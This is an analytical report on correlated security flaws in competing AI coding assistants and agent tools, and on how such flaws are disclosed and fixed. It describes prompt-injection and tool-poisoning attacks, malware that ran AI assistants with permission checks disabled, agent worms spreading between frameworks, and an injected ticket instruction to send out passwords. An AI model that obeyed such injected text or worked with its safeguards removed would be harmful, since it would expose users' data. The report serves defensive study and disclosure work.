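| Both firms use the algorithm | 43.9% each |

Whatever the other firm does, each does better with the algorithm. Both therefore adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than before.

To see why, suppose first that all the rankings are equally accurate, and consider the firm that chooses second. Let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the first and second candidates on its own list, and σ₁ the value of the first candidate on the list its rival used. By using its own list instead of sharing its rival's, the second firm gains on average

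E[(π₁ − π₂) × 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)]

where the last factor is 1 if the two lists have different candidates at the top and 0 if they have the same one. If the lists agree, the second firm has to take a second choice either way. If they disagree, it gets its own first choice, which in these models is usually better than the second choice on a shared list. A shared list removes this independent second look. A more accurate algorithm can make up for that loss from one firm's point of view. But it also takes the best candidate more often before the rival can choose, and the firm that adopts it doesn't bear that cost.

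In the example, the chance that either firm hires the excellent candidate falls only slightly, from 88.4 to 87.7 percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the loss from shared advice in a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

These numbers don't apply to vendors of agent tools, because those vendors don't compete for one candidate. A second look is still valuable, though, and a company loses much of that value when it uses the same model to write and review code.

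*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) helps explain when a second model is worth having. Training again on the same data can produce a model that doesn't share a failure if the failure depends on chance events during training, but not if the data lacks the relevant examples. Suppose a rare kind of case makes up one in 1,000 examples. A training set of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing none, in which case every model trained on it may fail on such cases. Tripling the data cuts that chance to 5 percent, while training ten models on the original data leaves it at 37 percent.

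### Average exposure and bad years

Suppose ten agent tools each have a tenth of all users, and each year attackers have a 10 percent chance of exploiting a serious flaw in any given tool. On average, these attacks expose 10 percent of users a year, whether the tools' flaws are independent or shared by all ten.

The worst years are very different, though. If the flaws are independent, attackers hit at least one tool in 65 percent of years. The chance that they hit at least half of the tools in the same year is

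P(5 or more of 10) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 10

or about 0.16 percent. If the tools share every flaw, nothing happens in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth the attack exposes everyone. The chance that it reaches at least half of the users is therefore 10 percent, about 60 times as high.

The averages are equal only under these assumptions. A developer who uses two of the tools has a 19 percent chance of exposure if the flaws are independent, but 10 percent if the tools share them. Schneier objects to mixed networks for this reason. Attackers may also work harder on a flaw that affects every tool, which would raise the 10 percent figure. Vendors who pool their effort on a shared component might lower it.

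Real products will be somewhere between independence and complete sharing. Reliability engineers have the same problem with backup sensors and valves, and they often use the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that it divides a component's failure rate, λ, into an independent part and a common-cause part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

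β is the proportion of a component's failures that come from a common cause. The model assumes that a common cause makes every component fail. The table applies this model to the ten tools, keeping each tool's total risk at 10 percent a year.

| β | Average share of users exposed | Chance of an attack on at least one tool | Chance of attacks on at least half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 65% | 0.16% |
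| 0.01 | 10% | 65% | 0.26% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 62% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 45% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A β of only 0.1 makes the bad year nearly seven times as likely, yet it hardly changes how often something goes wrong. A β this small would also be hard to notice in a list of incidents, because attackers would exploit about 90 flaws that each affected one tool for every flaw that affected all ten.

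The assumption that everything fails at once is too strict for most flaws in agent tools. The binomial failure rate model from 1977 instead gives each component its own chance of surviving a common cause. Suppose attackers exploit a shared flaw one year in five, and each tool has a 50 percent chance of containing it. Average exposure is still 10 percent. The chance that the attack reaches all ten tools falls to about 0.02 percent, but the chance that it reaches at least half of them rises to 12.5 percent. Partial sharing therefore isn't always safer than complete sharing, where that chance is 10 percent.

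Nobody seems to have measured how often attackers exploit a serious flaw in any one agent tool, what proportion of those flaws also affect its rivals, or how many rivals they typically affect. Public market-share figures are also poor, and many developers use more than one tool. The sweeps by companies such as Wiz and Mindgard can't be used to estimate β, because they count flaws that researchers found rather than flaws that attackers exploited, and researchers are more likely to publish shared flaws.

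Investigators can't simply substitute values of β from hardware. A checklist in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives a β between 0.5 and 10 percent, depending on the type of component, but its questions cover factors such as physical separation and environmental control. Rausand and Lundteigen also note criticism that its scores seem arbitrary. For now, the best an investigator can do is calculate the result for several values of β and publish all the results.

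### From downloads to exploitable systems

To estimate how many systems one flaw could affect, an investigator starts with downloads and narrows the count to installations, then to vulnerable versions, reachable systems and finally exploitable configurations. OX Security's headline figures for the way MCP starts local servers were more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers. Both figures come from earlier steps in this process, so neither is a count of exploitable configurations.

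According to OX Security, the official MCP kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust have been downloaded 150 million times. A company whose build system fetches a kit 200 times a day adds 73,000 downloads a year, so about 2,000 such companies could account for the total in one year.

OX Security's count of more than 200 open-source projects is a slightly better guide to the number of installations, although one project may have ten users and another a million. The number of copies that contact the vendor for updates each day would be a better guide, but usually only the vendor has it.

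Counting only vulnerable versions normally reduces the total a good deal, because many users have updated. With MCP it excludes none of the kits, since Anthropic kept the design, but it does exclude some products. LiteLLM, for example, has released a fix, so newer installations of it shouldn't count even though they still use MCP.

The next step is reachability, for which OX Security reports more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and "up to 200,000 vulnerable instances". Its summary doesn't explain how it got from the smaller number to the larger, so the 200,000 is best read as an upper limit. OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover*, a shorter summary of the same research, instead presents 200,000 as a minimum, with "200K+ exposed servers". It also gives the downloads as 50 million under a headline of 150 million.

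A more basic problem is that a public MCP server may not have the flaw, which arises when a client starts a local program from settings that an outsider can change. A server that only answers network requests may never start a program this way. A scan for public servers would also miss a vulnerable website that keeps its own MCP servers private. Smimite, who used the advisory to audit an MCP server, also found that the advisory describes a narrower problem than its headline suggests.

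Counts of public MCP servers vary widely. Trend Micro's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers* reports 492 without authentication or encryption in July 2025 and 1,467 a few months later. The security company Bitsight found roughly 1,000 without authorization controls in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (2026) put the number of detectable servers at more than 21,000 but confirmed only 640, about 3 percent, as production servers.

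A count of MCP servers depends on the definition, the method and the date. A search engine for internet-connected devices can list something as an MCP server just because its reply contains a certain word. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) used such engines only to find candidates, then sent each one the protocol's opening request and kept those that answered correctly. The date matters because 41.6 percent of the servers that *Exposed by Design* confirmed had disappeared within three days.

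Only some reachable servers are exploitable. *Exposed by Design* tested 414 and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, so at most about 16 percent had one. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) scanned 14,353 MCP servers and reported a serious finding in 11.1 percent, or about 7.6 percent after correcting for false alarms. It found no tool poisoning, the most discussed MCP-specific attack, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions. These rates cover many kinds of flaw, so multiplying either by 200,000 would not give the number of systems with the flaw that OX Security described.

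For that flaw, the last step is to find out who can change the settings. LiteLLM and Bisheng both require a login, but anyone can register for Bisheng. OX Security had shown that only six of the systems in its figures were exploitable, by running commands on six live services. The true number at the time was therefore at least six, and at most 200,000 if OX Security's upper limit is right. OX Security has published nothing that narrows that range much.

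Investigators often multiply separate percentages for each step, which can mislead. Suppose 10 percent of installations are reachable and 10 percent have a dangerous configuration. If the two are unrelated, 1 percent have both. If the same careless operators cause both, the figure could be as high as 10 percent. Investigators should therefore check configurations among the reachable systems.

An internet scan doesn't help estimate how many coding assistants on developers' own machines a flaw can affect, because an attacker reaches them through a project, a ticket or a web page that the assistant reads. The estimate depends on how many users let an assistant read material from strangers, and no vendor seems to publish that number.

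### Attacks that involved several agent tools

Attackers have already used behaviour that agent tools share. On 26 August 2025, they published altered versions of Nx, a popular build tool for JavaScript, through npm. The malware inside them collected credentials from developers' machines. It also looked for command-line assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and ran any it found with permission checks switched off to search for valuable files. It then posted the results in public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts.

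The attackers relied on a normal feature of the assistants, which accept tasks from any program the user runs. They didn't need a vulnerability in them, because their malware was already running with the developer's access. Since all three assistants understand ordinary English, supporting another vendor's product took very little extra work. The malicious versions were available for only a few hours, so Nx's usual download figures would greatly overstate the number of victims. Not every victim had an assistant installed, so the number whose assistants were used is smaller still.

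The evidence from 2026 is more limited. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors internet attacks, described scans for MCP servers and advised website operators to check for exposed configuration files from Claude Code, Cursor and Visual Studio Code. The scans indicate interest in these tools but don't show that an attack succeeded. OX Security has also announced that the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through npm in 2025, has evolved to involve MCP.

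*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) shows that an attack can spread from one agent platform to another. Zha and Wang tested three open-source agent frameworks, which they don't name because disclosure is still under way. In a controlled setting, an attack passed between different frameworks in a chain of three steps, without being adapted to each framework and with no human action after it started. They chose frameworks that keep files between sessions and connect to messaging channels, so the result doesn't apply to every agent tool.

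The beta-factor model doesn't cover this kind of spread. It covers common-cause failures, which reliability engineers distinguish from cascading failures, where one component's failure brings down the next. Where agents exchange messages, an attack on one product can therefore reach users of another even if β is zero, and the table of bad years would understate the risk.

No one appears to have published a rate at which attackers exploit flaws that researchers have disclosed in several agent products at once. The earlier sections described nine such groups of flaws: GhostApproval, the folder-trust flaw, ShadowMQ, the MCP launch mechanism, IDEsaster, Plugin4Shell, the GitHub workflows, EMBRACE and GuardFall. Their disclosures seem to record demonstrations by researchers but no confirmed attacks on users. Even if that is right, finding no exploited groups among nine is compatible with a true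 rate of up to about 28 percent. Most of these accounts also date from the day of disclosure, before criminals had time to use the details. Later attacks may be hard to recognise, because an agent that follows a stranger's instructions works under the user's own account, and its logs may contain only ordinary file reads and commands.

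## Disclosing one flaw to many vendors

An investigator who finds the same flaw in several agent tools has to warn every vendor without alerting attackers. Researchers normally do this through coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately and agree with the vendor on a publication date that leaves time for a repair. Until that date, everyone who knows of the flaw is under an embargo. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) cites a survey of about 400 researchers in which 92 percent followed some form of this practice and only 4 percent published full details immediately.

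Most disclosure guidance is written for one finder and one vendor, but FIRST, an association of security response teams, wrote its guidelines for flaws that affect many vendors. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD*, part of its guide to coordinated vulnerability disclosure, divides such cases by who can write the fix. In a vertical supply chain, one vendor fixes its faulty component and the others install the fix. In a horizontal one, each vendor has to fix its own code. CERT/CC considers horizontal cases rare and especially hard to coordinate. They don't seem rare among agent tools, since GhostApproval, the folder-trust flaw, Plugin4Shell, the GitHub workflows, EMBRACE and GuardFall all needed separate fixes.

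### Finding the affected vendors

If the flaw is in a shared component, the finder can report it to the component's maintainer, who can warn the companies that use it. This often works imperfectly because open-source maintainers rarely know all their users. FIRST also describes finders who report a component's flaw to only one company that uses it, so the others never hear about it. That company should pass the report to the maintainer or a coordinator.

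When a flaw comes from a design habit, no maintainer has even a partial list of affected products. The investigator's best substitute is a list of the products already tested and any untested ones with the same feature. That list can be very long. CERT/CC once identified more than 23,000 Android apps with flaws in how they secured their connections, and dealt with thousands of vendors. Its spot checks suggested that many of the developers had made the same errors independently.

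It is even less clear whom to tell about a flaw in how models work. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) discusses a warning that attackers can cause misclassifications in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. The researchers who invented the method could write another paper, but that wouldn't repair any product. Developers who use the method could change their products, but nobody has a list of those developers, and outsiders often can't tell which products contain such a model.

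Prompt injection raises the same problem, because no one owns the design that mixes instructions with data. An investigator can still notify the makers of the models that failed in tests and the harness vendors whose permission checks limit the damage. Some affected vendors will remain unknown. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes publication as one way to find them, since they may come forward after reading about the flaw.

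### Choosing a coordinator

A coordinator passes information between the parties, looks for vendors the finder has missed, and helps settle disagreements. CERT/CC's *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure* lists reasons to bring one in, including a finder with little experience or time, many vendors, and a dispute over the report. FIRST recommends choosing a lead if several coordinators take part.

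The owner of a shared component can often coordinate the disclosure, because the other vendors need its fix anyway. No vendor is in that position when six rivals have each made the same design mistake. One of them could volunteer, but it would learn about unrepaired flaws in its competitors' products, and FIRST warns that vendors sometimes withhold information for competitive advantage. The finder could also lead, but many finders are companies that sell security products and benefit from a dramatic announcement. A neutral organisation such as CERT/CC is therefore more useful when vendors have made the same mistake separately than when they share a flawed component.

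A coordinator can relay every message or put the vendors in direct contact. CERT/CC has used group calls and private mailing lists in its larger cases. These save time but can make agreement harder. CERT/CC also can't force anyone to take part. For example, SGLang's maintainers didn't respond to CERT/CC about the software's unsafe message loading before the flaws became public.

### Setting the embargo

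More vendors usually need more time, but they also make a leak more likely. As a made-up example, suppose each organisation that knows of a flaw has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. Two organisations would keep the secret for three months 89 percent of the time, but ten would do so only 55 percent of the time. Shortening the embargo to one month would raise the chance for ten to 82 percent. CERT/CC suggests shorter embargoes for larger groups because they are more likely to leak.

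Vendors' own policies can conflict too. If one vendor insists on publishing quickly, CERT/CC gives the coordinator three options: shorten the embargo for everyone, tell that vendor later than the others, or not tell it until publication. CERT/CC considers the last option almost always the worst. If the vendors are direct competitors, the one told later may suspect favouritism.

A flaw in a model makes it hard to decide when the embargo should end. If retraining never fully eliminates prompt injection, an embargo that lasts until the flaw is fixed might never end. The parties could instead set a fixed date, or wait until the harness vendors have limited what a model can do after a successful injection.

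### Sharing tests

FIRST asks finders to give vendors enough evidence to verify a flaw, and suggests that vendors can share demonstration tests with their peers. When vendors share a flawed component, one test may work for all of them. Separately written agent tools need a test of the security property that should hold, such as "the approval prompt names the file that will change". The finder can send this property to every vendor, but send each demonstration only to the vendor whose product it affects. A leak from one vendor would then reveal less about the others.

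For a flaw in a model, the report should give the number of attempts, the success rate, the model version and the harness. If the finder shares every example, the maker might train the model on just those examples, and the model would then pass the test but still follow a slightly different injection. The finder should therefore keep some examples back to check the repair.

### Publishing together and planning for a leak

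Ideally, all the vendors release their fixes on the same day and the finder publishes that day too, but at least one vendor is usually late. CERT/CC recommends a longer embargo for a vendor that has cooperated and has a reasonable explanation, but no finder needs to wait indefinitely. A company that hosts a model itself can change it for all users at once, while people who have downloaded an open model keep the old version until they replace it.

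The embargo also ends if the flaw becomes public early or attackers start to use it. The parties should then immediately publish whatever advice they have, so they need to prepare in advance some that works without a patch. For users of a coding assistant, the advice could be to avoid opening strangers' projects or to switch off the affected feature. CERT/CC advises against punishing those who seem responsible for a leak, while FIRST suggests that a group that shares embargoed information could expel them.

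FIRST also describes a compromise for cases with so many vendors that secrecy is unlikely to last. The finder or vendor announces that a flaw exists, names the product and gives a date, but doesn't reveal the type of flaw. The OpenSSL project did this on 28 April 2016, five days before it released fixes for its widely used encryption library. A similar notice about a shared design mistake would be harder to write, because naming six affected coding assistants would point attackers towards the features they have in common, and attackers may need few other clues.

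### How GhostApproval unfolded

The GhostApproval disclosure shows how hard this procedure is to follow without an upstream owner. On 10 February 2026, Wiz found that approval prompts in competing coding assistants did not show the file the assistant would actually change. It sent its first report two days later.

| Vendor | First report | Response | Days from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augment | 12 February | Acknowledged on 24 February | No fix after 146 days |
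| Anthropic | 14 February | Closed on 15 February as outside its threat model | Disputed |
| Google | 26 February | Fixed on 22 May | 85 |
| Cursor | 27 February | Fixed on 5 June | 98 |
| Cognition (Windsurf) | 2 March | Acknowledged on 23 June | No fix after 128 days |
| AWS | 5 March | Fixed on 27 May | 83 |

Wiz published on 8 July, while Augment and Windsurf were still unfixed. Its timeline lists no outside coordinator or common release date, though AWS offered to coordinate on disclosure. The first and last reports to vendors were three weeks apart. Windsurf's maker took 113 days to acknowledge receiving its report.

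CERT/CC's advice for a single vendor would have allowed Wiz to publish much earlier. Under that advice, a finder's obligation to a vendor effectively ends when the vendor declines to act, which Anthropic did on 15 February. But Wiz hadn't yet told Google, Cursor, Cognition or AWS. CERT/CC also considers a vendor unresponsive if it has left repeated messages unanswered for at least two weeks and, where no date was agreed, six weeks have passed since its last reply. If Augment's acknowledgement was its last reply, Augment could have counted as unresponsive by 7 April, when none of the three eventual fixes was ready. One vendor's refusal or silence therefore can't release a finder from an embargo that also protects other vendors' users.

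By July, there was less reason to delay disclosure because Google's fix had been available for 47 days, AWS's for 42 and Cursor's for 33. Anyone who studied those updates could have looked for the same mistake in Windsurf, so waiting longer would have hidden the flaw more reliably from Windsurf's users than from attackers. Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, could at least tell users of the two unrepaired products to watch for updates.

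In February, Anthropic replied that the scenario fell outside its threat model because users confirm that they trust a folder before a session starts and then approve the edit themselves. Wiz objects that people can't give informed consent to a prompt that names the wrong file. Wiz also noticed that Claude Code displays a warning from version 2.1.173 onwards.

On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that it had added the warning after an internal review and shipped it in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Anthropic received the report. An earlier refusal to comment on the change had been an automatic reply. Both accounts can be true, because a company can add a warning as extra protection and still deny that the lack of one was a vulnerability.

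The dates are harder to reconcile with Wiz's results. Wiz lists version 2.1.42 for Claude Code, which is later than the version Anthropic says added the warning. The warning may not have covered the case Wiz tested, or Wiz may have recorded the wrong version. Running the same test on versions 2.1.31, 2.1.32 and 2.1.42 could settle the matter. Mascellino's article of 9 July mentions Anthropic's rejection of the report but not the earlier warning.

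### An older case with a coordinator

In 2002, researchers at the University of Oulu in Finland used a set of tests called PROTOS to find flaws in many products that supported SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment. CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure, cites the case as an example of a flaw that originates in a protocol's specification or reference implementation, which usually means that every product with the feature needs a fix.

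The SNMP disclosure was a horizontal case like GhostApproval, in which many vendors each had to fix their own code. But CERT/CC, which coordinated it, had advantages that Wiz lacked. The products to check were those that implemented SNMP, and vendors could run an existing test suite on their own equipment. SNMP also had a written specification, whereas no standard defines what a coding assistant's approval prompt must show, so Anthropic could argue that its product worked as intended. Even so, CERT/CC still counts SNMP among the most complex disclosures it has coordinated.

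### Patches that reveal the flaw, and repeated discoveries

FIRST warns vendors that publishing a fix can reveal the same flaw in other companies' products. Anyone can compare the versions before and after an update, see which check the vendor added, and look for competing products that lack it. FIRST also recommends releasing security fixes separately from new features, which encourages users to install the fixes but also makes the added check easier to find. Plugin4Shell created a similar risk because Claude Code and Codex had fixes while GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not.

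A public fix doesn't reliably alert the other vendors, though. FIRST gives the example of djbdns, a program for looking up internet addresses that adopted a protection against forged answers in 1999. People discussed the protection on public mailing lists, but many competing programs lacked it until 2008, when a researcher demonstrated a practical attack. Httpoxy, a flaw in software that connects web servers to programs, was discovered in 2001 and rediscovered many times, but nobody checked all the similar products until attackers used it in 2016. That investigation produced 14 CVE numbers.

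Independent discovery also makes an embargo less useful. CERT/CC describes documented cases as relatively rare. One example is Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL flaw that briefly had two CVE numbers because two groups found it. AI may be making such cases more common. At a CVE Program forum on AI-assisted discovery on 30 July, participants complained of growing numbers of duplicate reports (CVE Program, 2026). Ken Williams of Broadcom described organisations that find a flaw themselves and then receive a report of it from an outsider months later.

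More than one team has already found the same flaw in an agent tool. Forever Security and Noma Security sent Anthropic equivalent reports about Claude Desktop one day apart. If Anthropic's account of GhostApproval is right, its own staff found the problem and shipped a warning five days before Wiz discovered it.

CERT/CC advises a vendor that receives a second report of a flaw to check whether it is independent of the first and, if so, to consider publishing sooner. This advice can fail when a flaw affects many products. Suppose Wiz reports a flaw to Cursor and Windsurf, and another researcher finds the same mistake in another vendor's product and reports it only to that vendor. No company has received a duplicate, so none has a reason to shorten the embargo. A coordinator that receives both reports could recognise the pattern, which is a good reason to involve one even if the finder can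 contact every vendor alone.

### When a shared flaw gets one CVE number, several or none

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), how many CVE numbers are assigned depends on whether products share faulty code. The current version took effect on 25 August 2026. A CNA is an organisation that can assign CVE numbers, often for its own products.

| What the affected products share | CVE numbers |
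|---|---|
| The same vulnerable code | One for all of them |
| No vulnerable code | Normally one per product |
| Possibly the same code, but the CNA is unsure | Normally one per product |
| A specification that developers can implement securely | One per vulnerable product |
| A specification that nobody can implement securely | One for all of them |
| A specification that may or may not have a secure use | Normally one per product |

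GhostApproval belongs in the second row unless someone finds common code. This is consistent with AWS and Cursor having separate numbers. But if SGLang's copy of vLLM's file contains the same faulty lines, the two projects should share one number. FIRST recommends a shared number for unmodified code because it helps customers see that they face the same risk.

How the MCP flaws are numbered depends on the CVE rules about specifications. LiteLLM, Flowise and other products have separate CVE numbers, which is consistent with the argument that developers can use MCP's launch mechanism safely. But this doesn't settle who is responsible, because a CNA should normally also assign separate numbers when it can't decide whether a secure use exists.

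A disputed design flaw may not get a CVE number. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability partly as something that violates "an explicit or implicit security policy". A vendor can argue that a deceptive file in a trusted folder doesn't violate any of its policies, and the finder can reply that a permission prompt implies a policy of naming the right file. The rules leave such cases to judgement, but a CNA that still can't decide after a reasonable effort should assign a number.

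If the vendor is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), it usually has the first opportunity to assign a CVE number. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root has to decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it must direct another organisation to assign the number. If the flaw is still private and the vendor denies it exists, the finder has to use the dispute process. So a disputed flaw can lack a number because nobody pursued it after the first refusal.

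Some of the rules make CVE numbers less likely for weaknesses typical of agent tools. An attack that gets past an inherently imperfect detector should not normally count as a vulnerability, so a filter that misses one prompt injection would probably get no number unless it had a specific bug or was fundamentally ineffective. A CNA can also decline to assign a number for a risky default setting that is well documented and widely known, but it cannot refuse one solely because the product uses AI.

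Model behaviour remains the hardest case. NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers generally belong to applications and frameworks, and that a model's susceptibility to hostile input is a statistical property for application developers to handle. NVIDIA makes both models and the software around them, so it has an interest in how the numbers are assigned. The CVE Program's AI working group has drafted a playbook on when AI flaws, including prompt injection, should get numbers. The group also thinks that most problems arise in applications, according to the *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*. Under that approach, a prompt injection that works on a model used in ten products might get ten numbers, one or none, depending on what each product's harness failed to prevent.

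If a flaw has no CVE number, users can remain exposed even after it is fixed. OpenSSL fixed a flaw in June 2015 that nobody recognised as a vulnerability until May 2016. FIRST notes that companies that installed the whole update were protected eleven months before those that copied only the numbered security fixes. A fork of an agent tool could similarly miss a fix that the original vendor released as routine hardening.

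### What European law requires

Disclosure to other vendors is mostly voluntary, but the EU now requires manufacturers to report some flaws to the authorities. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the online reporting system launched by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, is running.

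The duties cover only severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident.

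The Act applies to "products with digital elements" available in the EU, including apps and computer programs, so it appears to cover commercial coding assistants that users install. It is less clear how the Act applies to open-source projects. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) includes open-source stewards, organisations that support such projects, to the extent that they take part in developing a product. But according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, manufacturers report now and stewards will report "once applicable". The Act generally applies from 11 December 2027, according to ComplexDiscovery.

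GhostApproval would apparently not have triggered these duties, because there were no known attacks on users. If attackers later used the flaw against Cursor, its maker would have to notify ENISA and a national response team through the platform. Windsurf's maker would not have to do so until it had reliable evidence that attackers were exploiting Windsurf. The duty therefore doesn't replace a private warning from the finder to each vendor.

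Competing vendors send their reports to the same platform, which could still help the authorities notice a shared flaw. The national team that receives a report normally passes it to its counterparts in other EU countries. According to the European Commission, the team can delay this in exceptional circumstances on justified security grounds, which a further act of December 2025 sets out. A delay might protect vendors that haven't yet fixed the same flaw, but someone would first have to recognise that they have it.

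### Shared arrangements for AI flaws

No organisation seems to work specifically on coordinating the disclosure of flaws shared by competing agent tools. The closest arrangement is the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a six-month trial that would let leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to flaws they discover in other organisations' products. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also wants these companies more involved in the program.

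Participants in the pilot must have people validate the findings, check for duplicates, and notify the supplier before publishing a flaw. They can't assign a number for a product whose supplier is a CNA. For other products, they can assign one after 72 hours if no other CNA has. The programme also expects them to help pace disclosures so that suppliers can cope.

These rules could reduce duplicate reports, but the pilot covers flaws that AI companies find in any kind of software. It doesn't require a company that finds a flaw in one coding assistant to test the others or warn their vendors. Several likely participants also sell coding assistants, which may have the same flaw. An independent coordinator would still have to make sure that these participants' competitors received the warning at the same time.

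## Choosing where to fix a shared flaw

The best place to fix a shared flaw depends largely on its cause, because fixing a shared library doesn't protect the tools of a vendor that copied the library's code or made the same mistake independently.

### Copied code

Every copy needs its own patch, so someone first has to find the copies. Each patch usually takes little work, because the finder can adapt the original's fix and nobody has to agree on a new design. But the work adds up across many projects. If a flawed file has 300 copies and a researcher needs two hours to confirm each one and prepare a patch, the total is 600 hours, or about 15 working weeks, not including any follow-up with maintainers.

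Researchers will therefore start with the most popular projects, and the maintainers of small ones may never hear about the flaw. Publishing a search rule that developers can run on their own code would reach more of them than private messages. The original code also needs a fix or a prominent warning, even if its owner has archived it, because people may keep copying it.

Patching the copied lines can leave the same mistake elsewhere in the project, as SGLang's later flaws showed. Replacing the copy with a dependency is a more lasting fix, since later fixes arrive as ordinary updates. Some developers won't want this, because updates can also bring unwanted changes.

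### Safer defaults in a shared component

A change to a shared component can protect products whose developers have never heard of the flaw. For example, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) describes a protection that MCP's official TypeScript software kit included but left off by default. Without it, a malicious website could send requests through a visitor's browser to an MCP server on the visitor's own machine, if that server used HTTP and had no authentication.

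The Python kit had the same omission. According to GitLab, version 1.23.0 turns the protection on by default for servers that developers create in the standard way and that listen only on the local machine. Developers with custom set-ups still have to configure it themselves. This narrow default is unlikely to break servers that other machines need to reach, but it leaves some servers unprotected.

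On 1 April 2026, four months after the TypeScript advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026) reported the same omission in the Go kit. OSV's *CVE-2026-34742* lists version 1.4.0 as the fix. The publication dates don't show when the maintainers learned of each flaw, but one project published three kits with the same unsafe default and fixed each one separately. A single rule for all official kits, with a test that each must pass, would have dealt with the whole class.

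Safer defaults can also break existing products. If MCP's kits began refusing commands that a developer hadn't listed in advance, GPT Researcher's users couldn't add their own local servers until its developers changed the product. A maintainer can soften the change by first releasing a version that only warns, then applying the new default to new installations, and finally to everyone with a documented way to switch back. Existing users stay exposed in the meantime, and some vendors will switch back permanently.

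Changing a protocol takes even more work, because both clients and servers have to adapt. The Agentic AI Foundation called MCP's July 2026 revision the protocol's biggest update since launch. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* reported that companies would have 12 months to prepare, and that the revision moved critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and operators. That gives individual vendors more places to make the same mistake.

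### Rules for design habits

When several teams have separately made the same choice, publishing a rule as well as patching each tool can help teams that the finder never contacts, including those that haven't started building yet. The rule works best as a testable property, like the one about renewing approval after project settings change, because vendors can then choose how to meet it.

Writing such rules takes time, and vendors can ignore them. A voluntary rule might not have changed the folder-trust behaviour that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google defended. If a test always changes the same setting, a vendor can pass with a patch that checks only that setting. Testers should therefore vary the setting and keep some variations private.

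### Separating untrusted text from actions

Retraining a model can make prompt injection less likely to succeed in every product that uses that model. But every model in the injection competition failed at least sometimes, so the harness also has to limit the damage when an attacker fools the model.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Several of its designs let such text supply values, such as the body of a message, but not determine which actions the agent takes.

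Suppose a developer asks an agent tool to summarise a ticket and send the summary to Dana. A harness can separate the ticket's text from the choice of actions as follows:

1. A planning model sees the request and the available tools, but not the ticket. It writes a short program that reads the ticket, has another model summarise it, and sends the summary to Dana.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the ticket's text in a variable. The planning model can refer to the variable by name but never sees its contents.
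3. An isolated model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and writes a summary, which the software stores in a second variable.
4. The software sends the summary to Dana.

If the ticket contains an instruction for AI assistants to send the project's passwords to a stranger, the isolated model may write a misleading summary, but it can't open the password file or change the recipient, because the program was complete before any model read the ticket. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, works this way. It also records where each value came from, so the software can block private data from being sent to the wrong person.

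Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain this kind of tracking in detail. Their system, FIDES, labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and can also record who may read it. When the harness combines two pieces of data, x and y,

trusted(x, y) = trusted(x) and trusted(y)

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann, Ben and Caro may read a ticket, and Ben, Caro and Dev may read a file, only Ben and Caro may read a summary of both. The harness then checks each tool call and can block a consequential action if untrusted text influenced the choice, or a message if any recipient is not a permitted reader.

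A fixed plan can't handle a request whose next step depends on what the agent reads. FIDES can handle some of these requests by making the isolated model choose from a fixed list. For example, if the model chooses which of eight modules a ticket concerns, its answer conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. An attacker can cause the wrong choice but can't fit a new instruction into three bits.

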